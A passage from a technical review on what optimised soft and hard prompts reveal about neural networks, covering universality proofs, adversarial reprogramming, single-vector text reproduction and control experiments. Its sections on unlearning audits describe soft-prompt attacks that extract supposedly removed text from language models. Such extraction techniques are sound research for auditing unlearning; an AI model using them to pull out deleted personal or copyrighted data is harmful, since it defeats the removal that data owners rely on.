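apart from a factor that is a power of log n. Here d is the number of dimensions in which the points vary, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the function is. For a function with α = 1 on the surface of a sphere, d is 2 and the rate is n^(−1/2), so a prompt four times as long halves the error. In ten dimensions the rate is n^(−1/6), and halving the error takes 64 times as many soft tokens. No method can achieve a faster rate from n noisy examples, logarithmic factors aside, so using random weights costs nothing in this respect.

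The soft tokens also become longer as vectors. If a soft token has D numbers, its length grows at most in proportion to n^(2 / (2α + d)) / D + √D when all the network's weights are random. On the sphere, the first term is √n / D. Most of this length comes from β, which has to grow with the number of examples and the size of the random weights. The paper leaves open whether a prompt could use fewer than one soft token per example, and how far the result carries over to networks with several layers or with the other components of a full transformer.

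Earlier proofs of this kind relied on weights designed for the purpose. For example, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible inputs and outputs into a grid, so that only finitely many functions remain, and builds a transformer that can compute every one of them. The prompt then works as an index number for the desired function. With 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs there are 100^100 functions, and picking one takes 664 bits, the same number as writing out the 100 answers at 6.64 bits each. The weights contain the right function along with every wrong one, so the information that singles out the right function is all in the prompt. It would therefore be misleading to call the prompt a key that unlocks that function.

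Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, proved that even a transformer with one attention layer and one head can be universal in this sense. But a proof that a prompt exists may have little practical relevance. According to Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Hu and colleagues' construction for memorising data would need a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) numbers to fit just two input-output pairs with vectors of BERT's size.

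### How much one prompt can hold

There are sets of answers that no prompt can produce. For a given single-layer network that meets some mild conditions, Wang and colleagues construct two examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit at the same time. Both examples end in the same token, where the network has to produce its output, just as "Dante was born in ___" and "Donne was born in ___" end in the same gap. In a single layer, the attention scores between the gap and the soft tokens don't depend on the rest of the sentence. The prompt therefore adds a vector in the same direction at the gap in both sentences, and only its weight relative to the rest can differ. Wang and colleagues chose their examples so that no single direction works for both.

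They tested this with vectors of ten numbers. After a certain number of soft tokens, adding more no longer reduced the error, but retraining part of the network's weights brought it close to zero. They also proved that, for any single-layer network, some sets of n examples need at least n soft tokens, as long as n is smaller than the number of dimensions.

The kernel construction avoids the two-example problem because its query is the point x, so different points attend to the soft tokens differently. A deeper network may avoid it too. After one layer, the vector at the gap can carry information about Dante or Donne, and the next layer can use this to attend to different soft tokens in each case.

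For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues have a weaker result. If the weights and the soft tokens are small enough, two different inputs never produce exactly the same output vectors, so the prompt can't fit examples that require identical output vectors. This restriction matters little for facts, because "Florence" can be the most probable word in two sentences even if their output vectors differ.

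Meyer and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every transformer, random or trained, as long as its input vectors have a bounded length. Their argument compares two counts. A small change to the prompt changes the output by at most L times as much, where L is a constant of the network. Prompts that lie close together therefore have almost the same effect, which leaves a limited number of prompts that differ noticeably. The number of possible lists of answers, however, grows exponentially with the number of answers. When there are far more lists than distinguishable prompts, almost all lists are out of reach. If each answer is one vector, this happens when the number of answers k satisfies

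k > m · log(3Lr / ε) / log(r / 3ε)

where m is the number of soft tokens, r is the maximum length of a vector and ε is the permitted error. With invented values of r = 30, ε = 1 and L = 1,000, the fraction is about 5, so a prompt of five soft tokens cannot produce most lists of 25 or more answers. The limit depends heavily on L, which can be enormous in a deep network. If L were 10^100, the limit would rise to about 510 answers. Meyer and colleagues also prove that there is a ceiling which no increase in prompt length can overcome, but for vectors of 768 numbers their formula puts it astronomically high.

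Wang and Lin (2025) report in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* that randomly initialised transformers with optimised soft prompts memorise finite datasets effectively, and that shorter prompts suffice when the data have a simple structure. They also prove that a transformer of constant size can memorise n pairs of sequences of length N with a prompt whose length grows as √(nN), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 800 pairs of length 10, √(nN) is about 89.

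This result seems to allow more pairs than the limit from Meyer and colleagues, under which the number of pairs can grow only in proportion to the prompt's length. The two results may be compatible, because Wang and Lin let the network generate several tokens, and generating more tokens can make up for a shorter prompt. Meyer and colleagues count what a single pass through the network can produce at a fixed precision.

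All these limits concern how many different answers one prompt can give for different inputs. They would stop a short prompt from storing thousands of people's birthplaces in a random network, but not from producing a single birthplace that the experimenter chose beforehand.

### Repurposing image networks

Image researchers had already tried to steer random networks, using a method called adversarial reprogramming. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced it in 2018 with networks that recognise objects in photographs. They placed a small picture, such as a handwritten digit, in the centre of a large pattern and decided in advance which object label would stand for which digit. They then froze the network and optimised the pattern until the network gave each digit its assigned label. They used one pattern for all the digits, just as one soft prompt is used for all the subjects of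 a relation.

The method worked well on six trained networks but generally poorly on the same designs with random weights. Elsayed and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the random weights might be badly scaled. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) also had much worse results with random networks and concluded that reprogramming "usually fails when applied to untrained networks".

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, proved that it can succeed in a simplified setting. Their network has two layers and computes

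N(x) = Σ aⱼ · max(wⱼ·x, 0)

where the sum runs over the neurons and all the weights aⱼ and wⱼ are random. The task is to tell noisy copies of a pattern φ from noisy copies of its opposite, −φ. The noise flips each pixel with a probability of somewhat less than one half, and the network's output should be positive for φ and negative for −φ.

A neuron helps with this task if aⱼ and wⱼ·φ have the same sign. If both are positive, the neuron tends to switch on for φ and raise the output, and if both are negative, it tends to switch on for −φ and lower the output. In a random network, about half the neurons have mismatched signs, so they tend to lower the output for φ or raise it for −φ.

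Englert and Lazić construct an input change p that weakens these unhelpful neurons without affecting the helpful ones. It satisfies wⱼ·p = 0 for every helpful neuron and wⱼ·p = −√(d/u) for every unhelpful one, where d is the number of pixels and u is the number of unhelpful neurons. This gives one equation per neuron with d unknowns, so a solution exists if the network has no more neurons than pixels. As d grows, the expected accuracy can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent if the network's width, the size of the patterns and the difficulty of the task grow slowly enough. The experimenter needs to know φ to work out which neurons are unhelpful, so here too the input supplies the information about the task.

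Englert and Lazić also repeated the digit experiment on random versions of six realistic image networks. During the search, they kept the weights fixed, along with the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between other layers. With suitable initial values for these layers, reprogramming worked on all six networks. For some ways of combining the picture with the pattern, accuracy was not far below what Elsayed and colleagues had reported for trained networks. This supports the earlier suspicion that poor scaling was at least partly to blame.

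Training can make a network harder to steer. Englert and Lazić consider two-layer networks trained without limit on data in which examples from the same class point in similar directions and examples from different classes do not. Every neuron ends up pointing in one of two directions or fades to zero. On certain sufficiently hard new tasks, no input change raises such a network's accuracy much above guessing, although input changes can bring a random network of the same kind close to perfect accuracy on tasks of this type. How easily an input can steer a network is therefore a poor guide to what the network has learned.

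### An input that exists may be hard to find

Optimising an input may fail to produce the desired answer because no suitable input exists, because the gradient search misses one that does, or because the only suitable inputs need vectors far larger than a real word's embedding. The proofs for random networks mostly settle whether a suitable input exists.

The experiments in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* show that gradient search can fail to find a working prompt even when one exists. They compare the constructed prompt with one found by gradient search on the task of fitting a function on a sphere. When only the attention weights were random, the search did slightly better than the construction as prompts grew longer. When the embedding and readout were also random, the constructed prompt still worked, but the search learned nothing meaningful. For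 short prompts, the search's error was even higher than that of a trained network without a prompt, which can't fit the function at all.

According to the paper, the random weights were so large that they made the attention scores too large for a gradient method. When one score is far above the rest, softmax gives it nearly all the attention weight, and a small change to the prompt barely changes the output. The gradient is then close to zero, so the search has no direction to follow.

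A failed search on a random network may therefore only mean that the search got stuck. This could be why the random BERT did so badly on birthplaces.

An experimenter can check the size of the vectors. Meyer and colleagues report that the longest embedded vectors in the smaller BERT have a length of around 30. An ordinary search does not keep soft tokens within such a range. When Wang and colleagues optimised a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, a trained language model from Meta, the prompt's size kept growing until the error stopped falling. In Englert and Lazić's setting, by contrast, the input change can be ordinary in size. If the network has far fewer neurons than pixels, the change has a length of about √d, or roughly 1 per pixel.

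A search can also cap the length of the vectors. In the four-word readout, a maximum length of 1 would limit Rome's probability to 61 per cent, but Rome would still be the most probable word.

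## How much can be forced out of a trained network that never learned the text?

A single soft token can make a trained language model reproduce about a thousand words of a story it was never trained on. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text can be reproduced this way in models with up to 8 billion weights. A fact such as Dante's birthplace takes up a tiny fraction of that capacity.

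### One vector for one text

Kuratov and colleagues put one vector at the start of the input, where the first token's embedding would go, and keep the model frozen. For a chosen text of tokens t₁ to t_N, the program adjusts the vector e to minimise the total surprisal of the text:

L(e) = −Σ log P(tᵢ | e, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over all N tokens. The program makes at most 5,000 adjustments and stops early if the model ranks every token of the text first. Each text needs its own vector. The procedure is the same as optimising a soft token for "Florence", except for the length of the target.

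A counting argument puts a ceiling on what the vector can determine. A vector of d numbers, each stored in b bits, has at most 2^(d × b) possible values. If the model always outputs its most probable next token, each value leads to only one text. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^L texts of L tokens, so the vector can select any one of them only if there are at least as many vectors as texts. Taking base-2 logarithms gives

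L ≤ d × b / log₂|V|

Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, uses vectors of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector has 32,768 bits. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so naming one of them takes log₂ 128,256, or 16.97 bits. The ceiling for one vector is therefore 32,768 / 16.97, or about 1,931 tokens. The larger Llama-3.1-8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, which doubles the ceiling to about 3,862 tokens.

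This limit applies to arbitrary text. A model that had memorised a whole novel could reproduce it from a prompt of a few words, because the weights would supply nearly all of the information. But not every possible text of that length can be produced from a single vector.

The team tested passages from old books, passages from fan fiction and random sequences of dictionary words. They counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted over 99 per cent of its tokens correctly. For five of their models, the table gives the length in tokens of the longest text reproduced and the information gain, which measures in bits what the vector adds.

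| Model | Old books | Fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 (396 bits) | 80 (378 bits) | 65 (501 bits) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 (793 bits) | 192 (777 bits) | 139 (1,108 bits) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 (2,120 bits) | 512 (2,214 bits) | 316 (2,265 bits) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 (3,292 bits) | 1,024 (3,355 bits) | 460 (3,383 bits) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 (4,866 bits) | 1,568 (4,769 bits) | 792 (4,541 bits) |

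The team tested only certain lengths for the books and the fan fiction. The next length after 1,568 was 2,048, so the real limit for Llama-3.1-8B lies between the two.

The books come from PG-19, a collection that Kuratov and colleagues treat as part of the models' training data. The fan fiction appeared online after October 2024, too late for any of these models to have learned it. If the vector worked by retrieving memorised text, the books should have scored higher, but the two columns are almost the same. The method therefore works about as well on text the models have not memorised. This does not rule out that a model had memorised some particular passage, since a model can be trained on a book and retain little of its wording.

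The random words are stronger evidence for the same point. No training text contains those 792 tokens in that order, and the model can't infer each word from the one before it, so the order came from the vector.

Other teams have found the same effect. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes single vectors that make unchanged models output a given text exactly, and tests them on texts of several lengths, subjects and languages. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used two vectors and had the model predict all the tokens at once. The model got hundreds of tokens right, although it could not use earlier tokens to predict later ones.

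### How many bits the vector supplies

Token counts mix the vector's contribution with the model's own ability to predict English. After "once upon a", a model needs hardly any help to continue with "time". Information gain separates the two. It is the total surprisal of the text without the vector minus its total surprisal with the vector:

C = H(text) − H(text | vector)

If a passage had a surprisal of 4,000 bits without the vector and 50 with it, the information gain would be 3,950 bits.

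For Llama-3.1-8B, the average information gain was 4,866 bits on old books, 4,769 on fan fiction and 4,541 on random words. The largest and smallest differ by 7 per cent, less than the typical variation from one text to another. Kuratov and colleagues conclude that each model has a roughly fixed capacity, whatever the text. In the Pythia models, however, the gain was markedly higher on random words than on books, by 40 per cent for Pythia-1.4B. The gains on books and fan fiction agree more consistently, to within 5 per cent for all five models.

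If a model's capacity is fixed, a vector can make it reproduce a text only when the text's unaided surprisal is within that capacity. With a capacity of 4,866 bits, for example, a vector can make the model reproduce a text with an unaided surprisal of 4,000 bits. For a text of 6,000 bits, the best vector removes about 4,866 and leaves about 1,134, so the model still makes mistakes. The team found this pattern for both natural and random text.

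Kuratov and colleagues define information gain in bits, but training software usually computes surprisal with natural logarithms, which gives nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Another of their experiments supports reading the figures as bits. They compressed old books with arithmetic coding, which uses a model's predictions to encode text in fewer bits, and Pythia-160M shrank the books by a factor of 6.77. At 8 bits per character before compression, this leaves 1.18 bits per character, or about 5 bits per token if a token averages a little over four characters. The information gain of 396 for texts of about 80 tokens also comes to about 5 per token, which would be more than 7 bits if the unit were nats. This check is rough, but a mistake about the unit would mean that the capacities are larger than stated.

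Specifying a token chosen at random from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so 4,541 bits could specify about 268 tokens. If the model knew nothing about Dante, a one-token answer such as "Florence" would need about 17 bits from the prompt, or fewer if the model already gave Italian cities a higher probability. A false or absurd answer may need more, because the model may give it a lower probability than a random pick would. But even a surprisal of 30 bits would use less than 1 per cent of one soft token's capacity.

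Kuratov and colleagues also calculated that the vector is large enough to store the whole text letter by letter. It takes up 65,536 bits, or 8,192 bytes, and the 1,568-token text needs only about 80 per cent of that. The search uses 4,866 bits, about 7 per cent of the vector's capacity. One reason is that many different vectors produce the same text. When the team started the search from different random values, the resulting vectors for the same text were hardly more alike than vectors for different texts.

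The network still supplies most of the information needed to produce the text. Specifying 1,568 tokens without any knowledge of language would take about 26,600 bits, and the vector supplied fewer than 5,000. Most of the rest came from what the weights encode about English in general. For 792 tokens of random words, the total is about 13,400 bits, and the vector supplied about a third. The model can't predict the next random word, but it can often predict the end of a word from its first token.

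The passage is still forced, because the weights supply only what it shares with other English writing and the rest comes from the vector.

More vectors can hold more text. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, somewhat less than 16 times as many as with one. With 32 vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, nearly the longest input it accepts. From such trends, Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce all of *The Hobbit*, though they did not test this.

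### How reliable the capacity figures are

Kuratov and colleagues count correct tokens using teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding text at every step. Even if the model gets the fourth token wrong, it receives the correct one before predicting the fifth. In ordinary use, a model has to continue from its own output, so one early mistake can lead it to produce a different text.

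*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment both ways. For texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96 per cent of the tokens right with teacher forcing but only 40 per cent on average when generating freely. Another table in the paper gives 99.72 per cent and about 1 per cent. The remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, where they disrupt free generation most.

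The team therefore changed the search to add one token at a time. The new search first adjusts the vector until the model outputs the text's first token. It then adds the second token, continues from the current vector, and repeats this until it can no longer get every token right within a set number of steps. On 50 passages from old books, Llama-3.1-8B freely generated an average of 1,438 tokens without error (standard deviation 380), so the claim about a thousand words holds under this stricter test. The information gain was 4,391 bits, close to the earlier figure.

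Each of these numbers is what one particular search found, so a better search may find more. Kuratov and colleagues got 160 tokens of old books out of Pythia-1.4B, while Tarasov and colleagues got between 188 and 558 from the same model, depending on the step size. Tarasov and colleagues also raised the average for SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model, from 335 tokens to 957 by confining the search to fewer dimensions.

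The results for the smallest models differ more. Kuratov and colleagues report 80 tokens for Pythia-160M, but when Tarasov and colleagues tried 32 tokens, the model got only 68 per cent of them right, even with teacher forcing. Their stepwise search reached about 11 tokens. Different search settings may explain the gap. Even 11 tokens are more than most one-word answers in fact tests require.

The number of bits also depends on what the search tries to maximise. A model that outputs its most probable token will write "Florence" whether the probability is 40 or 99 per cent, as long as no other token is more probable. The extra confidence adds to the information gain without changing the output. Tarasov and colleagues changed the loss so that the search focused less on making correct tokens near-certain. Llama-3.1-8B then reproduced 1,557 tokens with an information gain of 2,141 bits, compared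 with 1,424 tokens and 4,644 bits for the usual loss. The capacity in bits is therefore not strictly a constant of the model. For a single fact the difference hardly matters, because even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the number of bits needed for one token.

Including a real question in the input does not seem to reduce how much text an optimised vector can force out of the model. In one experiment, Tarasov and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B between 128 and 1,024 tokens of the preceding text and optimised the vector only for the text that followed. The vector could make the model reproduce 353 to 364 further tokens, about as many as without the preceding text. An experimenter who adds a soft token to "Dante was born in" should therefore have about as much control over the output as one who uses the soft token alone.

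### What makes a network easy to force

Larger and better-trained models tend to have a higher capacity. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but Kuratov and colleagues measured 2.7 times as much information gain on old books in the Llama model. They suggest that training quality affects how much of a vector a model can use. Later results for Pythia-1.4B reached over 1,600 bits, so part of this difference came from the search. The result is still a problem for the argument that an optimised input shows knowledge, because it suggests that general training can make a network easier to force into producing text it has never learned.

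To see which parts of a network matter, Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first one, two, four or eight layers and briefly retrained them. With only the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector could still make the model reproduce 97 tokens exactly. This rose to 184 tokens with two layers, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32. The paper describes capacity as rising steadily with depth, but SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with its first eight layers and 335 with all 24. A one-layer network has probably lost most of its factual knowledge, yet 97 tokens is enough for many one-word answers.

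Reproducing a text also differs from being able to use it. Tarasov and colleagues gave models four-option questions about how a short passage continues. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 61.9 per cent of the time. When they put an optimised vector that encoded the passage in front of the passage itself, accuracy fell to 40.8 per cent. On a test in which the model had to write its answers, the optimised vector brought accuracy close to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. When they stopped the first few layers from attending to the optimised vector, the model chose as well as before but could no longer reproduce the passage.

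Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model without giving it a usable representation of the text's meaning. The multiple-choice experiment supports the claim about steering better than the claim about meaning. It shows that the vector disturbs the model even when the model is also given the passage, but it does not test what the model can do when the vector is its only source for the passage.

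### Soft prompts as a check on unlearning

The practical importance of this capacity is clearest in unlearning, the attempt to remove information from a trained model. A developer may have to remove personal data, copyrighted books or instructions for dangerous activities. The most reliable method, exact unlearning, is to train a new model without the material. This is very expensive, so developers usually try approximate unlearning, which changes the existing weights until the model no longer seems to have the information.

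After unlearning, an auditor has to find out whether the information is gone. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues used soft prompts to extract text that models had supposedly unlearned. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues tested whether such a result means that unlearning had only hidden the text.

They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Llama-2 cannot have learned about these authors in its original training, because it was released in 2023, before TOFU existed. The team compared this original network with a version trained on TOFU and with seven further versions, from which they had then tried to remove some of the authors using different methods. One method lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, and another trains the model to reply "I don't know".

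For each question, the program added soft tokens and optimised them to make the network output the TOFU answer. If it failed within 3,000 steps, it doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The team reasoned that the answers should take more soft tokens to extract if unlearning had worked. The table gives the average number needed, with standard deviations for the first two rows.

| Network | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
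|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 ± 3.25 | 3.11 ± 3.15 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 ± 3.35 | 3.21 ± 3.19 |
| After unlearning, seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The original Llama-2 needed 0.12 more soft tokens than the version that had learned about the authors, while the original Llama-3 needed 0.10 fewer than its corresponding version. Llama-3 came out after TOFU, so only the original Llama-2 is certain to have lacked the information. When the team allowed 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

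An auditor who extracts an answer from a supposedly cleaned network cannot tell from this whether unlearning worked, because the same procedure extracts the answer from a network that never learned it. This conclusion depends only on the original Llama-2 and needs no statistical test.

Chen and colleagues also claim that the answers are equally hard to extract from all the networks, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They compared every pair of networks with a t-test and found no significant difference, but the test was not very sensitive and could have missed a real difference.

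The smallest p-value was 0.509, for the Llama-2 version trained to say that it does not know. That version needed an average of 3.40 soft tokens, up from 2.95 before unlearning. Given the standard deviations, a difference of 0.45 produces this p-value if each average comes from about 47 measurements. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference then runs from roughly −0.9 to 1.8, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a 60 per cent increase. With ten times as many measurements, the same difference would have been significant at the 5 per cent level.

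The doubling rule makes the averages noisy. If the search starts with one soft token, the only possible counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Suppose 45 out of 100 searches need one soft token, 21 need two, 21 need four, 10 need eight and 3 need sixteen. The average is then 3.0 and the standard deviation 3.1, similar to the published figures, although almost half the searches needed only one soft token. A few difficult questions can change such an average substantially. In a similar experiment on Harry Potter, removing three questions lowered one network's average from 4.12 to 1.61. Comparing the networks question by question, using the same questions for each, would have removed much of this noise.

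A more basic problem with counting soft tokens is that the count can hide large differences in what networks know. Suppose, with invented figures, that an answer has a surprisal of 90 bits in a network that never learned it and 10 bits in one that did. One soft token can hold thousands of bits, so the count would be one in both cases. It goes above one only when the search gets stuck, which is why allowing more steps brought every answer down to one or two soft tokens. The count therefore depends more on the search than on what the network knows. A finer measure, such as the number of bits the prompt has to supply, might still detect a difference that Chen and colleagues could not see.

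### Random strings

The original Llama-2 could guess parts of TOFU's answers, because they are ordinary English about writers and their books. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised soft prompts for random strings, drawing each character independently from 94 letters, digits and symbols. Neither the training data nor the preceding characters help to predict the next character in such a string.

One soft token was enough to force out strings of 150 characters, and ten were enough for strings of over 400. At each length, the team found a working prompt for all five strings it tried, though it had to restart some searches. (The paper's introduction gives the lengths as 150 and 400 random "tokens", but the experiment's description and results give them in characters.) The team says that 150 characters is longer than any text in TOFU.

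Each character carries log₂ 94, or 6.55 bits, so a string of 150 characters carries about 980 bits and one of 400 characters about 2,600. The network could not have supplied any of those bits, so the output was entirely forced. Both figures are well below the limit. One vector gave Llama-3.1-8B over 4,500 bits in the random-word experiment, and Chen and colleagues say they stopped at 400 characters because of limited computing power.

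To explain the result, Chen and colleagues compare their soft prompts with prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen model to a task by training a soft prompt on many examples. An audit that optimises a prompt for one question and one answer is an extreme case of prompt tuning. The prompt has been trained on the answer, so the model should be expected to give it. They warn against calling an unlearning method ineffective just because such a prompt elicits the answer.

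They do not claim that current unlearning methods work, and one of their own observations suggests that the methods don't. A published version of Llama-2 that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter output all of the information when the researchers reworded the questions by hand and put them in chat format. This is better evidence of remaining knowledge than a soft prompt could give, as long as the reworded questions didn't contain the answers.

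### Hard prompts have less room

Chen and colleagues suggest that hard prompts might be more suitable for audits, because they are weaker at extracting a given answer. The same counting argument as before shows how much weaker. There are |V|^m hard prompts of m tokens, so a hard prompt can carry at most

m × log₂|V|

bits. With the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, this is 17 bits for each hard token, compared with a ceiling of 65,536 bits for each soft token. A hard prompt of ten tokens can carry no more than 170 bits. It could not force a random string of 150 characters except by rare luck, and supplying the 4,866 bits that one vector added for old books would take at least 287 hard tokens.

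This limit does not rule out forcing a short answer. In principle, one hard token can carry enough information to select "Florence" from the whole vocabulary, and ten can carry enough for a short phrase. A real search will use only part of this capacity, because the network may not respond differently to every prompt and the search tries only a small fraction of them. Comparing the length of a hard prompt with the length of its output is more informative for longer passages, and some measures of memorisation rely on this comparison.

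Searching for hard prompts also takes a lot of computing power. Chen and colleagues note that attackers often use them to force only the beginning of an answer and hope that the model will continue by itself. They consider it unclear whether this would bring out a specific passage that a model had unlearned. But if it did, the continuation would be better evidence than the beginning. If an auditor optimised a prompt for only the first ten words of a deleted passage and the network then wrote the next hundred correctly, the search could not explain those hundred words, because they were never part of its target.

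## Which control experiments separate the network's contribution from the optimiser's?

When a search makes a network output "Florence", the experimenter needs to know whether the same search would have worked on a network without the fact. To find out, the experimenter can change the network, change the target, or repeat the search from other starting points. The table lists six such controls.

| Control | What changes | What stays the same |
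|---|---|---|
| Random network | All the weights | Architecture, target, search |
| Redrawn embeddings | The vectors that stand for tokens | Trained layers, target, search |
| False target | "Florence" becomes "Verona" | Network, question, search |
| Random string | "Florence" becomes a string such as "k7#Qz" | Network, question, search |
| Repeated searches | The starting point of the search | Network, target, amount of computing |
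| Matched control network | Whether the training text contained the fact | Architecture, other training, target, search |

### Control tasks and control functions

Researchers had already met this problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal states. For example, a probe might use the vector for "love" in a given sentence to predict whether the word is a noun or a verb there. If the probe does well, the network's states may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples.

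Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test. They gave each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawn so that common tags stayed common, and the word kept its tag in every sentence. A network can't have learned these tags from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

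They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 per cent of the real tags right and 92.8 per cent of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, scored 97.2 and 71.2, a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes are about equally good on real tags, but the linear probe's score is better evidence about ELMo because that probe is worse at learning arbitrary tags. Shrinking the first probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on whether a high score reflects the network or the probe.

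Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, changed the network's states instead of the labels. If T is the label and R the network's vector for a word, the vector's information about the label is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the average surprisal of the label and H(T | R) is what remains of it once the vector is known. A control function c removes some of the information in R. For example, it might replace the vector for "love" in a particular sentence with one fixed vector for "love" in all sentences. The gain is the information that the control function removed:

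G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits. One kind of fixed word vector left only 0.39 bits of uncertainty, so most of the information needed to tag a word is in the word itself. BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of H(T).

Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity because it penalises probes for memorising. They see no difference between learning a task and finding the information in the network. They point out that BERT computes its vectors from the sentence and that, under a mild assumption, someone could recover the sentence from the vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT.

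Anyone with a complete table of birthplaces can look up Dante's from his name alone. The dispute over optimised inputs is about whether such a table is in the network's weights or in the prompt. The mutual information between names and birthplaces is the same in both cases, so it can't settle the dispute. A useful control has to compare what the same search achieves with different networks or different targets.

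### A random network

A random network has not been trained on any text, so its correct answers must come from the search or from chance. If the search fails on a random network, we learn much less, because training changes both what a network knows and how easily an input can steer it. Comparing a trained network with a random one can't separate these two effects.

AutoPrompt got no correct answers from random BERT, but for six relations it made pretrained BERT give the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time. For one of these relations, the position that a sports player plays, Zhong and colleagues report that AutoPrompt scored 41.7 per cent with pretrained BERT and 0.0 with random BERT. The prompt makes pretrained BERT answer "midfielder" for almost every player, which is right for about 42 per cent of them. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't show that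 BERT knows the positions of 41.7 per cent of the players.

The control with redrawn embeddings suggests that the trained layers are the reason. On continents, AutoPrompt scored 57.5 per cent on BERT with trained layers and redrawn embeddings, and 0.0 with all the weights random. The searches were equally long, and every correct answer was "Antarctica". Neither network could connect a glacier's name with a continent, because both had random vectors for names and continents, but the one with trained layers was easier to steer with real tokens. Zhong and colleagues had expected something like this. They included the control with redrawn embeddings because testing only a fully random network might lead researchers to underestimate what a search can learn from the training facts.

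Li and colleagues showed the same effect in GPT-2 in their experiment with prefixes and arbitrary word labels. They also trained two ordinary probes on the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct tags.

| Method | Pretrained, real tags | Pretrained, arbitrary tags | Random, real tags | Random, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
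| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix is the most trustworthy of the three methods if judged by the random network, because it does hardly better on real tags there than a constant answer. But its selectivity on pretrained GPT-2 is only 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 and 40.8 for the probes, which makes it the least trustworthy by that measure.

Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to a false assumption behind control tasks, that the network contributes nothing to learning arbitrary tags. When random weights replaced the trained ones, accuracy on these tags fell for all three methods, and it fell most for the prefix. Li and colleagues suggest that a prefix, which acts inside the network's layers, can redirect a trained network's processing, whereas the noise in a random network hinders learning. They say the question needs further study.

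Li and colleagues controlled the targets in one experiment and the representations in another, and the prefix ranked first under one control and last under the other. This suggests that experimenters working with optimised prompts can't simply choose whichever control is easier to run, although Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) had argued in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the two are equivalent if the control is random.

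A random network can also be easier to exploit than a trained one. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe got 96.3 per cent of real tags right with this network and 96.6 per cent with ELMo's trained second layer, so training seemed to have added almost nothing. But on random tags, the probe scored 75.7 per cent with the untrained network and 65.2 per cent with the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that individual words were easier to recognise in the untrained network's vectors, so the probe could memorise a tag for each word. With the trained layer, it could memorise less and had to rely more on what ELMo had learned.

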